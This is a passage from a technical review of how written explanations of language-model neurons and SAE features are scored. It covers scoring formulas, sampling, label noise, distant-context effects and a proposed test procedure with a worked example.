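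Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, developed a general version of this for image neurons, using importance sampling. Their estimate of the correlation is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

where $S$ is the sample, $p_i$ is the chance of drawing input $i$ if all inputs are equally likely, and $q_i$ is the chance the evaluator actually gave it. The tildes mean that each value has had the mean subtracted and been divided by the standard deviation, and the label's mean and standard deviation are themselves weighted estimates. The ideal $q_i$ is proportional to the size of $\tilde a_i \tilde c_i$, but nobody knows the labels before collecting them. The study therefore used rough labels from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and added a small constant so that every image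 had some chance of selection.

Sampling guided by rough labels needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same error. Sampling in proportion to the squared activation (plus a constant), which doesn't require rough labels, was worse but still much better than uniform sampling. In the full study, two raters judged 90 images for each explanation, at a cost of $0.72 per explanation. Having three raters label the whole dataset would have cost about $600.

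For text, a small language model could provide the rough labels, although the study didn't test this. The sampling rule would also need adjusting for very rare units. For the explanation "the word 'stop'", if the rough labels were perfect, about 93% of the draws would go to the ten active tokens and 3% to the inactive occurrences of "stop". In a sample of 90, the evidence that the explanation is too broad would then come from only two or three draws. Fixing the number of draws for each group, as in the 30-label example, avoids this problem.

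Gao and colleagues found precision "extremely expensive" to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they replaced the English explanations with patterns that a program can match. Their method, an improved version of one called Neuron to Graph, starts from a text that activates an SAE feature and finds the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces tokens in that ending with padding to see which positions could hold any token. This produces short token sequences with wildcards. For one feature, these patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and for another, 0.06 and 0.05. Matching takes almost no compute, so precision is easy to measure, but few patterns of this kind could express an idea like "college towns".

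### How many tokens a score needs

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how quickly each score settles as the sample grows. With 95% confidence, the error in plain accuracy (the share of all tokens classified correctly) is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the sample size. Recall, precision and IoU have the same bound, but $m$ then counts only the tokens that enter the formula's denominator. For recall these are the active tokens, and for precision the labelled ones.

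In the "stop" example, the bound is 0.04 for accuracy, which is calculated from all 1,000 tokens. It is 0.21 for the precision of "the word 'stop'" and 0.43 for recall, which is calculated from only ten tokens. Getting recall to within 0.1 takes about 185 active tokens, which requires 18,500 tokens of text for this neuron and nearly two million for one that is active on 0.01% of tokens. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are usually smaller. But the bound assumes independent samples, and neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent.

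In simulations by Yan and colleagues, estimates of accuracy settled fastest, both for an ordinary concept and for one present in 0.1% of inputs. They suggest switching to another formula when AUC settles too slowly. For rare units, accuracy would be a bad choice because it hardly depends on the explanation, which is also why it is easy to estimate. It is 0.97 for "the word 'stop'", 0.996 for the narrow explanation, and 0.99 for an explanation that never applies to anything.

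Wrong labels are as much of a problem as small samples. Suppose the explanation is correct, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", but the scorer mislabels 1% of tokens at random. This produces about ten false positives, as many as there are active tokens, and F1 falls from 1 to 0.66, below the 0.75 that the narrow explanation gets with perfect labels. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.99. The scores that are best at detecting broad explanations are also the most sensitive to these labeling errors, because false positives lower them in the same way whether the explanation is too broad or the scorer applies it too broadly.

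Crowd workers in the image study got about 13% of labels wrong, which would reduce F1 in the example to 0.12. To correct for these errors, the study combined the workers' votes using Bayes' rule. If 1% of images contain the concept, the probability that a particular image contains it is only 6% after one "yes" vote, 31% after two and 75% after three. The study used these probabilities as labels, replacing the flat 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image, and reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the ratings.

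### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

To compare formulas systematically, Oikarinen and colleagues started from units with a correct explanation and damaged its labels in two ways.

- **Missing labels:** set each positive label to 0 with probability one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
- **Extra labels:** give positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until there are twice as many as before. This imitates an explanation that is too broad.

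A sensible formula should give the damaged labels a lower score. After every formula is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each test measures the percentage of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. To pass, a formula must exceed 90% on both tests, for real units and for simulated ones whose activations match the labels exactly.

The ideal units show why some formulas fail. Let $g$ be the share of tokens on which the unit is active. At first all scores are 1. Doubling the labels leaves the true positives at $g$ and adds an equal share of false positives, so

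$$F1 = \frac{2g}{2g + g + 0} = \frac{2}{3}$$

F1 falls by a third, and $g$ cancels, so the fall is just as large for a rare unit as for a common one. For balanced accuracy, recall stays at 1. The inactive tokens make up a share $1-g$ of the text, and $g$ of that now has a wrong label, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{1-2g}{1-g}\right) = 1 - \frac{g}{2(1-g)}$$

When an explanation applies twice as often as it should, balanced accuracy falls by $g/(2(1-g))$, where $g$ is the fraction of tokens on which the unit is active. The fall is 0.056 for a unit active on 10% of tokens, 0.005 at 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%, and the last of these is below the threshold of the test. For a typical SAE feature, balanced accuracy is therefore almost the same for the right explanation and for one that is twice as broad.

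For missing labels, the same arithmetic again gives an F1 of 2/3, while precision stays at 1. Correlation falls to about 0.71 in both tests when the unit is rare. Plain accuracy fails both tests because it falls by only $g/2$ in one and $g$ in the other.

Of the 18 formulas, five passed: F1, IoU, AUPRC, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the means). Two, WPMI and inverse AUPRC, were borderline. WPMI comes from information theory and depends heavily on a setting that the evaluator must choose. Inverse AUPRC, which FADE uses, fails only for concepts present in about half of all inputs, so it should be safe for rare units. The remaining eleven failed at least one test. They include the inverse AUC and mean activation difference used by CoSy and PRISM, and correlation with top-and-random sampling.

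The real units came from both image and language models. For two image classifiers and two sizes of GPT-2, the table gives the percentage of units whose score fell in the missing-labels test, followed by the percentage whose score fell in the extra-labels test.

| Formula | ViT-B/16, output neurons | ResNet-50, hidden neurons | GPT-2 small, output neurons | GPT-2 XL, output neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
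| Recall | 96 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Precision | 46 / 100 | 47 / 100 | 47 / 100 | 49 / 100 |
| F1 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 100 |
| IoU | 95 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 100 |
| Balanced accuracy | 96 / 24 | 100 / 21 | 98 / 10 | 100 / 9 |
| AUC | 95 / 30 | 87 / 49 | 94 / 44 | 96 / 49 |
| Inverse AUC | 21 / 100 | 47 / 100 | 34 / 100 | 29 / 100 |
| Mean activation difference | 49 / 100 | 46 / 100 | 50 / 100 | 49 / 100 |
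| AUPRC | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 91 / 98 | 94 / 100 |
| Correlation | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 98 / 45 | 85 / 51 | 69 / 48 | 75 / 51 |

The language results closely match the image results, though balanced accuracy did somewhat worse on GPT-2 and AUPRC passed by a smaller margin. Precision scores near 50% in the missing-labels test because randomly removing labels is about as likely to raise precision slightly as to lower it.

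The top-and-random version used 25 inputs from the most active 0.2% and 25 random ones. Its results on the ideal units fit the explanation from the "stop" example. If a unit is active on 1% of inputs, the chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of the extra labels is about 22%, and the score fell in 22.6% of simulations. If a unit is active on 0.1% of inputs, the chance is 2.5%, and the score fell in 2.7% of simulations. When the score didn't fall, it was nearly always because the sample contained none of the extra labels.

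Combining two formulas that each fail a different test can sometimes produce one that passes both. On the ideal units, the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy passed both tests, as did the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC. The oldest example is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which each fail one test.

### Units whose meaning is known

The second comparison, like *CoSy*'s check on output neurons, used units with a known correct explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every unit against every candidate explanation and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. They measured this with the AUPRC over all pairs, which is 1 when every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one and about 0 when scores are random. Averaged over ten settings, correlation had the highest AUPRC at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. Correlation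 computed with top-and-random sampling got 0.66.

One test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, used the 1,000 classes as candidates. Another added broader categories and units to represent them.

| Formula | Average of ten settings | ImageNet classes | ImageNet with broader categories | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
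| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

When the only candidates are classes, nearly any formula works, including recall. Once the candidates include broader categories such as "dog" alongside individual breeds, recall drops to 0.08, because it scores the broader category at least as high as the breed. In the GPT-2 settings, each explanation was a single token, so no candidate was a broader version of another. That is probably why recall and balanced accuracy beat F1 there. The GPT-2 results support correlation, but they provide little evidence of how well any formula would reject an overly broad explanation, which is the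 most important mistake to detect.

The gap between the two versions of correlation also overstates the harm from biased sampling. One version used the whole dataset and the other only 50 inputs, so part of the gap must come from sample size.

### How far the results apply to hidden neurons

The GPT-2 units in both comparisons were output neurons, not the hidden MLP neurons that most explanations describe. A language model has one output neuron for each possible next token, and the neuron's value is the probability the model gives that token. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the output neurons for the 500 most common tokens on about 205,000 tokens of web text. The correct explanation of each neuron was its token, so they could label the text by checking which token came next. They did not test hidden language neurons with contextual meanings, for which somebody would have to judge the labels.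 The only hidden neurons in the study came from image classifiers, and the "correct" explanation for each of these was the category with the highest IoU.

The test failures should still carry over. The derivation for balanced accuracy uses only the four counts, so it holds for any rarely active unit, whatever the unit responds to. It is less certain that the successes carry over, since, as Oikarinen and colleagues say, passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good formula.

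The test results call for caution partly because the tests add labels to random inputs. A real explanation that is too broad adds them to related inputs, such as "stop" in other phrases, and a hidden neuron may be weakly active on some of these. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether this matters for images by replacing the random extra labels with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The same formulas passed, but the figures for some others changed a lot. For example, balanced accuracy rose from 0% to 65%, which is still a fail.

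The five successful formulas also have weaknesses. Cosine similarity, for example, depends on a unit's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one set of image units, cosine similarity's result on the known-meaning test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other formulas were unaffected. Hidden neurons often have a non-zero average, so correlation is the safer choice.

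F1 and IoU require a cut-off for counting a unit as active, and a poor cut-off can make their scores unreliable. In the missing-labels test, half of the concept labels are removed, which should lower the score. For a network trained to recognise scenes, both metrics passed this test on average, but their scores fell for only 57% of the output neurons. A likely cause is a cut-off so high that far fewer images counted as active than contained the concept. Halving the labels then halves the overlap and nearly halves the denominator, so the score hardly changes.

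Correlation needs no cut-off, but strong activations dominate it. Suppose the neuron in the "stop" example activates at 10 after "don't" and only 2 after "won't". The correlation for the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" rises from 0.77 to 0.99, although the explanation still misses four of the ten active tokens and its F1 stays at 0.75. Reporting correlation together with precision and recall at a stated cut-off would reveal the omission.

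*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested SAE features on a property with exact labels, whether a token begins with a given letter. For each letter, it looked for the feature that best identifies those tokens. In SAEs with few features active at once, the chosen feature was active almost only on tokens beginning with that letter, but it missed many of them. In SAEs with many active features, it was active on most of those tokens and on a lot of others. Precision alone would have made the first kind of SAE look excellent, and recall alone the second, so the paper used F1.

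The feature with the highest F1 can still be a poor match. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared two ways of assigning an SAE feature to a token's first letter: choosing the feature with the highest F1, and choosing the smallest feature that covers the letter. The two methods chose the same feature in 63% of cases. In the rest, the feature with the highest F1 covered only a small part of the letter's tokens or had nothing to do with the letter. No feature matched a letter exactly. A ranking by F1 should therefore include the scores, since the top candidate may still fit poorly. A token's first letter doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so these results don't show how well the formulas work for units that respond to context.

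## Scoring explanations that depend on distant context

For some units, the few words around a token are not enough to label it correctly, because attention may have brought in the relevant information from hundreds of tokens earlier. Evaluators usually mark the active token and show the explainer or scorer only a short window around it, so the text that accounts for the activation may be missing.

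### Why the active token can mislead

A neuron might be active throughout French text, including on commas and numbers. If its strongest activations fall on "de" and "que", an explainer that receives those tokens marked may write "French function words", which misses most of what the neuron does. If they fall on commas, it may write "commas". The scorer's task is easier because a few words are usually enough to recognise French. But a window from a table of football results in a French newspaper might contain only names and numbers, which may not be enough to identify the language.

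Suppose a neuron is active on the second mention of a person's name. The marked tokens are "Moreau", "Okafor" and "Lindqvist", so the explainer writes "surnames", which is too broad because it also covers first mentions. The correct explanation is "a name that appeared earlier in the text". But a scorer that reads only eight tokens on each side of "Moreau" has to guess whether the name appeared on the previous page. The correct explanation may then score lower than "surnames".

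Real neurons come close to both examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron in a model with about a billion parameters that is active on the word "return" in the programming language Go, but not in the many other languages that use the same word. It also describes neurons for natural languages such as French. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a German neuron in a small model. Replacing its activation with the average value raised the model's prediction error on German text by more than 10%.

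Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, found an MLP neuron that resembles the second-mention example. It activates on many unrelated tokens, but only when they belong to a sequence that has already appeared in the text. An explainer given only the marked tokens would have little evidence of this pattern.

Foote and colleagues also measured how well the token alone predicts activity. They studied a six-layer model whose design encourages each neuron to have a single meaning. For each neuron, they recorded which tokens had activated it in ten of its top texts, then predicted activity on the same tokens in ten others. These predictions caught most activations, with recall staying above 0.75, but their precision fell from 0.45 in the first layer to 0.20 in the last, where four out of five predicted activations didn't occur.

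SAE features can depend on context in the same way. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the output of attention layers instead of MLPs. One feature is active on a token if "board" came right after that same token earlier in the text. In "blackboard: shared black", it is active on the last "black". Other features are active when the current sentence is a question or when the whole text is about pets.

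### How far back activations reach

*ADAG* uses the term "locality bias" for the assumption that the active token is enough to describe a unit, and tests the assumption on the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The test divides each activation among the tokens of the text. The amount credited to token $i$ is

$$\text{Attr}_i = x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial m_u^{(l,t)}(x)}{\partial x^{(i)}}$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the vector with which token $i$ enters the model and $m_u^{(l,t)}(x)$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$. The gradient measures how quickly the activation changes as the vector changes. Multiplying it by the vector estimates how much of the activation that token supplied. If a neuron simply computed $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 4$, the attributions would be 6 and 4, which add up to the activation of 10.

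Language models aren't linear, so the method treats each non-linear step as multiplication by a constant set from the text being analyzed. It also leaves out the calculation that decides which tokens attention draws on.

The experiment used 128 random neurons from each layer and the first 128 tokens of 1,000 web documents. For each neuron, it measured how much of the attribution fell on nearby tokens in the 20 texts with the strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activation only in the first three of the model's 32 layers. In the other layers, nearby text became increasingly inadequate.

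This is strong evidence that activations depend on distant text, but it doesn't show how much text is needed. Suppose the French neuron is active at the end of 120 French tokens that all contribute equally. The last eight tokens would receive only 7% of the attribution, but they might be enough on their own to keep the neuron fully active. The results may therefore overstate how often a short window would fail. On the other hand, no document had more than 128 tokens, so the experiment couldn't detect dependence on anything further back.

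Foote and colleagues measured more directly how much text a neuron needs, using the shortening step that Gao and colleagues later adapted for SAE features. Starting from the token where a neuron was most active, they added the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reached half of its original value. On average, neurons in later layers needed much more text. A neuron's activation tended to jump when they added an important token. For example, a neuron in the fifth layer depended on the phrase "category: reptiles" and the token "idae", as in "Gekkonidae", the scientific name for a family of geckos. The distance between "idae" and the most active token varied, but the activation rose sharply wherever "idae" occurred.

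Distance matters for a neuron's effects as well. ADAG multiplies the activation by the gradient of an output score, which estimates the neuron's contribution to a possible next token:

$$\text{Contrib}_j = m_u^{(l,t)}(x) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{M}(x)_j^{(s)}}{\partial m_u^{(l,t)}}$$

where $\mathcal{M}(x)_j^{(s)}$ is the model's score for next token $j$ at position $s$, which may be later than $t$. On 100 documents, the experiment looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct next token. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time. Early neurons had the more distant effects, whereas later neurons had the more distant inputs. This makes sense, because information from an early layer still has many attention layers ahead in which to travel, and a late neuron has many behind it.

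### Explaining attributions instead of activations

If the active token is uninformative, an explainer can read text marked to show which earlier tokens contributed to the activation. Kissane and colleagues showed human readers both where a feature is active and which earlier positions contributed to its activation. For the output of a single attention layer, the contributions of earlier positions can be separated exactly once the attention pattern is fixed, because the output is a weighted sum over those positions.

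*Circuit Insights* (2025) automates a similar idea for learned features rather than neurons. Its method traces a feature's activation through attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer, and describes the resulting patterns. For one feature in layer 12, grouping texts by these traces and masking the rest of the input revealed patterns that the activations alone didn't show.

*ADAG* scores descriptions of attributions by simulation. The explainer receives text with the high-attribution tokens marked, and the simulator predicts attributions instead of activations. For input descriptions, *ADAG* uses the explainer and simulator that Choi and colleagues trained on ordinary activations, since the format is the same. For output descriptions, Claude Haiku 4.5 predicts how much the neurons raise or lower each possible next token.

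The comparison with people used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers had already sorted the neurons involved in the Dallas answer into eight groups, such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", and each description covered a whole group. On inputs, a human expert's descriptions scored an average of 0.779 and the model's 0.774. On outputs, the expert's scored 0.648 and the model's 0.812. The model scored much lower than the expert on the inputs of "say Austin" (0.437 against 0.665), but its output scores matched or exceeded the expert's for every group.

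These scores are high compared with those from ordinary simulation, but the task is easier. The prompts are single short questions with nearly identical wording, so no relevant word is very far away. The simulator also scores each description on the same prompts the explainer used to write it, and the model's result is the best of 20 attempts. A fair test of distant context would use new, varied and much longer texts.

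A good attribution score also can't replace a test of when the neuron is active. For the second-mention neuron, the description "the first mention of the same name" might predict the attributions perfectly in every text where the neuron is active, without showing whether the neuron is active on all repeated names or only some.

Attribution can also miss a cue altogether. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) applied a gradient method to groups of directions in a model's activations. The scores usually spread so evenly over the text that the highlights were invisible until the researchers rescaled them. Keeping the attention pattern fixed gave more plausible results, but when a sequence A, B was followed later by another A, the method highlighted only B, although all three tokens mattered. It missed the two As because the match between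 them had determined the attention pattern, which the method held fixed. The same error could affect attribution for the second-mention neuron, which depends on a match between two names.

### How much text the scorer reads

Evaluations use windows of very different lengths. Chen lists the sizes used in several public pipelines, including SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used 32-token sequences, as did Paulo and colleagues.

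| Window in tokens | Used in | Tokens before the most active one |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Neuronpedia's stored examples for an SAE on GPT-2 Small | usually 8 |
| 21 | SAEBench | usually 10 |
| 32 | Paulo and colleagues; van der Ben and colleagues | 0 to 31 |
| 64 | Chen's own test windows | 0 to 63 |
| 127 | Neuronpedia's stored runs for Gemma 2 2B | 0 to 126 |
| 512 | *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | 0 to 511 |

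The last column matters more than the total length. In a window centred on the active token, about half the text comes after that token and can't affect the activation of a neuron in a GPT-type model. A 17-token window therefore contains only eight earlier tokens that could have influenced the activation. By ADAG's measure, eight tokens were enough only in the first three layers of Llama.

A long window doesn't solve the problem if the marks are on the wrong tokens. PRISM's explainer reads 512-token excerpts, with marks on tokens whose activation is in the top tenth for that excerpt. For the French neuron, a French excerpt would have marks on an arbitrary tenth of its tokens, and the explainer would have to notice that the unmarked text was equally relevant.

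The network can also process more text than the scorer reads. In Chen's test, the network processed up to 127 tokens of a document after the start-of-text token, and the scorer read 64 of them, so some activations could depend on words the scorer never saw. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled their corpora as separate 32-token sequences, which avoids the mismatch, but only because a unit has no distant text to depend on.

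Chen tested how window length affects simulation scores for 43 SAE features in GPT-2 Small. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Each feature had up to 20 active passages and five inactive ones, and Chen cropped each passage in four ways.

| Position of the active token | 17-token window | 64-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.462 | 0.380 |
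| Random | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Shorter windows raised the score by 0.084 on average, and raised it for 40 of the 43 features. Centring made almost no difference (−0.006). These results don't show that 17 tokens give a better evaluation, because a longer window contains more inactive tokens on which the scorer can wrongly predict activity, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Chen also didn't select features for their dependence on distant text. For a feature that does depend on it, a longer window might raise the score by including the cue. Scores from windows of different lengths therefore aren't comparable, and a higher score after shortening the window isn't evidence that the removed text was irrelevant.

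### The start-of-text token

Evaluators who crop a passage and run it through the network again can easily make a more serious mistake by leaving out the special token that language models often receive before the first word of a text. Chen recomputed activations for SAE features in GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia's 17-token snippets. The median correlation with Neuronpedia's own values was 0.082 without the start-of-text token and 0.978 with it.

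Activations at the first position in a text are unusual. Without the special token, the first real word took that position, and its internal vector was about 29 times as long as the median for the other words. In a typical feature, 84% of the total activation fell on that word. Dropping the first position from the comparison restored the correlation to 0.985, so the rest of the snippet was hardly affected. An explainer given the uncorrected activations would describe most of the features as active on whatever word came first.

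The start-of-text token also posed a problem in *ADAG*, but for a different reason. It received most of the attribution in later layers, so the study excluded it before measuring how much fell on nearby words. Otherwise, nearly every neuron in those layers would have appeared to depend on the beginning of the document. The paper suggests a link with attention sinks. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention across tokens, and heads often put most of it on the first token when there is no useful information to retrieve.

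The 0.978 also suggests that not every unit needs a long window. Neuronpedia cut its snippets from longer texts, and the stored values probably come from those longer texts. If so, a 17-token crop reproduced the activations of a typical feature almost exactly. This was one SAE on the residual stream (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) of a small, old model, and the snippets centre on each feature's strongest activation. The result may not hold for MLP neurons in larger models, but it is a reason to check how much text a unit needs before scoring it on long contexts.

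### Averaging over a whole turn

Another response is to change the unit. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train an SAE on the average of a model's internal vectors over a whole turn of a conversation:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn and $x_t$ is the vector at token $t$. Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual words, so the features tend to describe topic, style or behaviour. For example, in one turn a chatbot answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind, while an ordinary SAE's features described only digits and arithmetic.

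Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on the internal vectors of Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared lists of feature descriptions on 2,000 turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. In one test, a language model used a list to pick the turn it described from ten. In another, it compared two lists and chose the one that described the turn more completely. For ordinary SAEs, the researchers ranked the features in each list by either the sum or the maximum of each feature's activations over the turn.

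| Features | Right turn picked from ten | Average share of completeness comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Per token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Per token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |

Per-token features were better at identifying a turn, because a rare word can be enough to identify one. Turn-averaged features gave a fuller description and also picked out broad topics in documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training example. However, Der and colleagues present only a couple of such documents.

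These tests judged many descriptions together and didn't check whether any individual explanation was correct. Scoring a single turn-level explanation would still be simpler than scoring a token-level one, since a scorer could read the turn and decide whether the explanation applied. This approach suits explanations such as "text in French", but not "the second mention of a name", because averaging removes the name's position. A turn's average can also depend on earlier turns, so a scorer may still need to read distant context.

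Two of their results also bear on how far to trust gradient attribution in long texts. They wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. For the turn-averaged features, the related paragraph always received a larger share of the attribution than it did with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. They also changed features directly and compared the effects with the attribution estimates. The two agreed substantially, but less so as conversations grew from two turns to six.

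### A procedure for contextual explanations

Parts of a better test already exist, but most were developed for other purposes or for units other than MLP neurons. The procedure proposed below combines them, and nobody seems to have tried all of it on written explanations of MLP neurons.

| Step | What researchers have published | What is inferred here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute activations on full documents, with the start-of-text token | Chen's comparison with and without the token | Using documents much longer than the expected distance to the cue |
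| 2. Shorten the earlier text to find how much the neuron needs | Foote and colleagues, for MLP neurons in a small model; Gao and colleagues, for SAE features | Putting the start-of-text token back before each shortened text |
| 3. Give the scorer that much text | – | The whole step |
| 4. Change the distant cue and keep the nearby text fixed | Tests on units in older networks, attention heads and attention-layer SAE features | Using the change to score a written explanation |
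| 5. Compare with the best local explanation | Foote and colleagues' comparison with lists of tokens and short phrases | Making the comparison with written explanations |

For step 2, let $a_k$ be the activation when the network receives only the start-of-text token, the $k$ tokens before the active token, and the active token itself, and let $a$ be the activation on the full document. The necessary length is the smallest $k$ for which $a_k \ge 0.5a$. Foote and colleagues chose the cut-off of one half by trial. Calculating the necessary length for many active texts is worthwhile because the distance to a cue varies. If eight tokens are nearly always enough, the ordinary methods will do without the remaining steps.

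In step 3, every test item for a neuron should have the same amount of earlier text, for example enough for 90% of the active items. If active items had longer windows than inactive ones, the scorer could tell them apart by length. The active token still needs a mark, but the scorer should judge whether the explanation applies *at that point in the text*, since "a name that appeared earlier" isn't a property of the marked word.

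A scorer checking whether a name appeared earlier can stop once it finds the name, but it needs the whole document to confirm that the name did not appear. When the explanation describes an exact pattern, a program is a better labeller. Kissane and colleagues wrote one for the "board" feature and ran it on a million tokens. Strong activations matched the pattern closely. The program also found 68 cases that fitted the pattern but where the feature was inactive. In these cases, "board" was clearly not a sensible next word, often because the text repeated something else more strongly.

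Step 4 tests whether the distant cue matters or merely tends to occur in the same texts as the activation. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) is the oldest precedent here. It studied LSTMs, an earlier kind of network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The study replaced the earlier part of a text, kept the later part the same and measured how long each unit's activation remained different. It also shuffled the earlier words. The two changes had similar effects on most units, so which words were present seemed to matter more than their order. Most units with long memories were affected for longer by replacement than by shuffling, which suggests that they relied on coherent text.

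Kissane and colleagues made much smaller changes. In one experiment, they took texts in which two consecutive tokens repeated an earlier pair, and replaced one token so that only one still matched. One attention head almost stopped attending to the token that had followed the earlier pair (average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05), while another head in the same layer still averaged 0.43.

The researchers also studied sentences that introduce two people, as in "John and Mary", and then mention one of them again as giving something to the other. If John is the giver, the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Three SAE features seemed to indicate whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and". To test this, the researchers ran the model on altered sentences, took the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name, and inserted them into the model's computation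 on the original sentence. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43% of the model's preference for "Mary". Changing the names and adding filler text, while keeping the order around "and", preserved 93%. As the explanation predicts, replacing "and" reduced the preference more than the other changes did.

To score a written explanation in this way, an evaluator would make pairs of texts. For the second-mention neuron, one text is the original and the other has a different name at every earlier mention. The replacement should have the same number of tokens, so that later tokens keep their positions. A control edit should replace an unrelated name, which shouldn't affect the activation if the explanation is right. The French neuron has no single cue to replace, so the evaluator would have to translate all the earlier text and keep a final stretch that looks the same in both languages,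 such as a list of names and dates.

An explanation that describes only the nearby text has to make the same prediction for both texts in a pair. If the edit switches the neuron off, such an explanation is right about exactly one of them and scores 50%, which makes step 5 informative. For a fair comparison, the local explanation should get as many attempts as the contextual one and be scored on the same test items.

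### A worked example

In this invented example, a set of full documents contains 1,000 mentions of people's names, of which 400 are repeats and 600 are first mentions. The neuron is active on 360 of the repeats, 40 of the first mentions, and nothing else. The proposed explanation is "a person's name that appeared earlier in the text".

An explainer given short windows of text suggests "a person's name" and "a surname on its own". The second explanation is a reasonable guess, since writers often give the full name first and only the surname later. That explanation applies to 500 mentions, and the neuron is active on 300 of them.

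Shortening the text shows that 250 earlier tokens are enough for about 90% of the active repeats. Suppose the earlier mention of a repeated name is within those 250 tokens in 90% of cases but within eight tokens in only 20%, and that these proportions are the same whether or not the neuron is active. Suppose also that the scorer makes no mistakes about the text it reads and answers yes to the proposed explanation only if that text includes the earlier mention.

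| Explanation | Earlier tokens shown | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's name | 8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| A surname on its own | 8 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A name that appeared earlier | 8 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| A name that appeared earlier | 250 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| A name that appeared earlier | whole document | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The best explanation has the lowest F1 with eight earlier tokens, but with 250 its F1 is clearly higher than that of both local explanations. A careful choice of formula wouldn't supply the labels that are missing with only eight tokens.

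The evaluator then takes 100 repeats on which the neuron is active, all with the earlier mentions more than eight tokens away, and replaces those mentions with another name. The neuron becomes inactive in 85 of the edited texts, compared with only 4 when the evaluator replaces an unrelated name instead. The proposed explanation predicts activity in all 100 originals and in none of the edited texts, so it is right in 185 of 200 cases, or 92.5%. A local explanation makes the same prediction for both texts in a pair. It can be right about only one text in each of the 85 pairs where the activation changed, and about both texts in the other 15, so it can't exceed 115 of 200, or 57.5%.

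If the neuron had instead stayed active in most of the edited texts, the F1 of 0.85 would have been misleading, because repeated names would have predicted the activation well without causing it. The evaluator would then have to look for a cause closer to the name, such as the way writers refer to a person they have already introduced.

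## Testing what the neuron does to the model's output

Every score based on activations measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations, not how the neuron affects the model's output. If an experimenter sets the neuron's output weights to zero, it can no longer affect the rest of the network, but its activations stay the same because they depend only on earlier computations. An explanation that predicted those activations well will still do so. A causal test instead changes the activation and checks whether the model's output changes in the way the explanation implies.

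### Active on all and only the inputs described

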